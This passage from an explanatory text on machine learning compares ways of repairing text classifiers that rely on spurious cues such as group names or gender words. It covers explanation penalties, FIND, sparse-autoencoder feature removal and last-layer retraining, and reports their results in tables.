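The penalty still lets the classifier use a name together with its context. If "black" matters only next to certain words, its average effect over many surroundings can be small. Kennedy and colleagues compared SOC with plain masking, which keeps the original surroundings and so also penalises the name's interactions with those surroundings. They also tried deleting the names from all texts. The table shows averages over ten training runs. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

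| Method | Gab: precision | Gab: recall | Gab: F1 | Gab model: news articles flagged | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront model: news articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Names deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Masking penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
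| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

The Gab results are persuasive evidence for the diagnosis. Three ways of weakening the names' influence on the classifier reduced false positives in news articles, and the stronger SOC penalty reduced them more than the weaker one. Deleting the names worked nearly as well on the news but made the classifier miss more hate speech, presumably because it needs information about whom a comment attacks.

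The stronger penalty lowered the false-positive rate on news articles from 22% to 10% but raised it on Gab posts from about 9% to 12%. The Gab rates are calculated from the average precision and recall, which imply that ordinary BERT wrongly flagged roughly 107 of the 1,214 harmless posts and BERT with the stronger penalty wrongly flagged roughly 143. With the weaker penalty, the rate on Gab stayed at about 9%, so that version is the better repair for a service that moderates Gab.

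Some of the new errors may come from words the model started relying on in place of group names. After the penalty, words such as "poisoned", "infection" and "punished" rose into the top 20, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned from the context of group names. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" did too, and they have no obvious link to hate. Kennedy and colleagues don't test whether these last three words caused false positives.

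The penalties slowed training. One pass through the Gab data took about 5 minutes for ordinary BERT, 13 with the masking penalty and 20 with SOC.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reproduced the results only in part. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty raised accuracy on the news articles from 70.5% to 74.6%, which was less than the variation between runs. On Stormfront, the stronger penalty lowered this accuracy slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%. The masking penalty reached 90.2% on Gab but lowered F1 from 60.1 to 56.5. So the reproduction supports the diagnosis better than it supports SOC as the best repair.

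### Whether a penalty only hides the cue

A penalised classifier might learn to keep the explanation scores low while still using the group names in a way the scores don't capture. Wang and colleagues looked for this in a 2025 study of penalties based on many explanation methods, in models from BERT to the Qwen3 family of large language models.

The penalties consistently narrowed the gaps in false-negative rates between groups, usually with little loss of accuracy. The researchers then swapped group names in the inputs to the penalised BERT models and checked whether explanations still gave those names high scores in the predictions that changed most. Explanations based on masking or gradient size still did. Explanations based on attention, which score each word by the weight the network gives it when combining words, became much less informative, especially after a penalty on attention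 itself.

When a developer repairs a classifier by penalising an explanation's scores, a low score from that same explanation is therefore poor evidence that the repair worked. Swapping the names is a better check. Measuring the effect of name swaps on a few hundred validation texts also picked out the fairest model more reliably than any explanation method did.

### Switching off features by hand

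Another approach is to look inside the classifier for the parts that carry the bad pattern. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, did this with small convolutional networks, an older design that scans a text for short runs of words. Their networks summarised each text as 30 numbers, called features, before a final layer chose the label. The procedure was:

1. Draw a word cloud for each feature, showing the training phrases that activate it most.
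2. Ask ten crowd workers which label the cloud suggests, if any.
3. Switch the feature off if the majority's answer differs from the label that the feature supports.
4. Retrain the final layer on the original data without those features.

Two of the experiments concerned gender. One classifier decided whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the other detected abusive tweets. Each bias measure in the table is the gap between the error rate for texts about men and the overall error rate, plus the same gap for texts about women, so 0 is best.

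| Classifier and rule | Features switched off | False-positive bias | False-negative bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Surgeon or nurse: crowd vote | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse: strict rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive tweets: original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive tweets: crowd vote | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
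| Abusive tweets: strict rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowd vote reduced bias in the biography classifier but increased it in the tweet classifier. Many of the tweet classifier's features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which combine abuse with a reference to women. The workers reasonably judged these phrases relevant to abuse and left the features on. Retraining the final layer on the same biased tweets may then have given those features more weight.

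Under the strict rule, one annotator switched off every feature whose main phrases included gender words. The tweet classifier's bias fell below its original level, but the drop was about as large as the variation between runs. F1 fell by four points.

FIND gave clearer results with an irrelevant cue. A classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned the names of frequent writers, such as "Keith" and "Gregg". Disabling about 14 features lowered F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious and atheist websites. A small loss on data where the cue predicts the label, together with a larger gain on data where it doesn't, usually indicates that a spurious pattern has been successfully repaired.

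The method doesn't scale easily. BERT's final representation has 768 features instead of 30, and a single feature may respond to several unrelated patterns. On LSTMs, the word clouds were a less reliable guide to what each feature did.

### Removing features from a language model

One way to deal with mixed features is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a language model's internal numbers into a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a female pronoun, so people can judge it more easily.

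Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these entries, also called features, in a repair procedure named SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance depends on each feature, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these features, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

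The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels didn't indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. They inspected 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

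| Classifier | Profession correct | Prediction matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on it. Further training on the same biased data didn't restore that reliance. SHIFT also needed no examples of male nurses or female professors, which every form of rebalancing requires.

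The test was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the researchers had built gender into the data and so knew what an irrelevant feature would probably look like. Someone who did not expect a gender cue might have kept some of the 55.

Later work has automated the procedure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge the features and reported improvements on both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the test into a benchmark with the score:

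score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

By this measure, SHIFT's original result before further training was (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare autoencoders. For example, *Aligned Training* (2026) presents an autoencoder training method that improved the scores on Pythia-160M.

Finding the influential features now also takes less computation. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the estimates of each feature's effect with a regression on recorded activity inside the model. They report that this takes much less computation and performs comparably on a task that tests generalisation to new data.

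Developers may not need sparse autoencoders for this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found them promising for identifying spurious correlations, but got similar results with simple methods that don't use them. Those methods are a better place to start, since training an autoencoder takes a great deal of computation.

Removing features also works better for some flaws than others. It can stop a classifier from using gender or a writer's name, but switching off a feature for "failure" would amount to Repair C. The Solaris review requires a new exception, which setting features to zero is unlikely to create.

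### Retraining the last layer

The repair that takes the least computation trains only a new final layer, as in the earlier test for a representation flaw. For the word "failure", the training set would have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, both among those with the word and among those without it. In a two-label BERT classifier, the final layer has 1,538 of the model's about 110 million adjustable numbers.

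Retraining the last layer works only if the representation already contains the information the task needs. In Alavi's experiments, retraining the last layer of a network pretrained on a large set of photographs raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four planted cues, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. That network had relied so heavily on the cues that it had hardly learned what the animals look like.

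The cue may still influence the classifier even when the accuracy improves. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst groups but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations. The developer should therefore repeat the counterfactual edits on the repaired classifier and not rely on accuracy alone.

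### What a failed repair shows

A repair can fail because the diagnosis was wrong or because the repair didn't reduce the cue's effect on the classifier. To tell which, the developer has to count the errors and also measure the cue's effect again, for example by comparing the classifier's predictions on new reviews with and without the word "failure".

| Effect of the cue | Errors blamed on it | Most likely reading |
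|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | The diagnosis was right, if the control repair doesn't do the same |
| Falls | Remain | Something else causes the errors, or has taken the cue's place |
| Unchanged | Remain | The repair didn't work, so the diagnosis is still untested |
| Unchanged | Fall | The improvement came from something else, such as extra training |

The crowd vote on abusive tweets probably belongs in the third row. The vote did not disable the features that linked women with abuse, so the rise in bias was no reason to doubt that the classifier had learned such a link. Alavi's 19.0% is a similar case, in which retraining the last layer failed even though the researcher had planted the cues and knew the diagnosis was correct.

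Only the second row counts against the diagnosis, and even that result could be explained by a replacement cue. If favourable reviews containing "failure" are still misclassified after the word has lost its effect, the developer can generate new explanations for those errors. If "mess" or "flawed" now drives them, that would suggest a replacement cue. If no other word has gained influence, the classifier may never have learned how "glorious" changes the meaning of the words around it, and adding more examples of that construction would be a better repair than weakening "failure" further.
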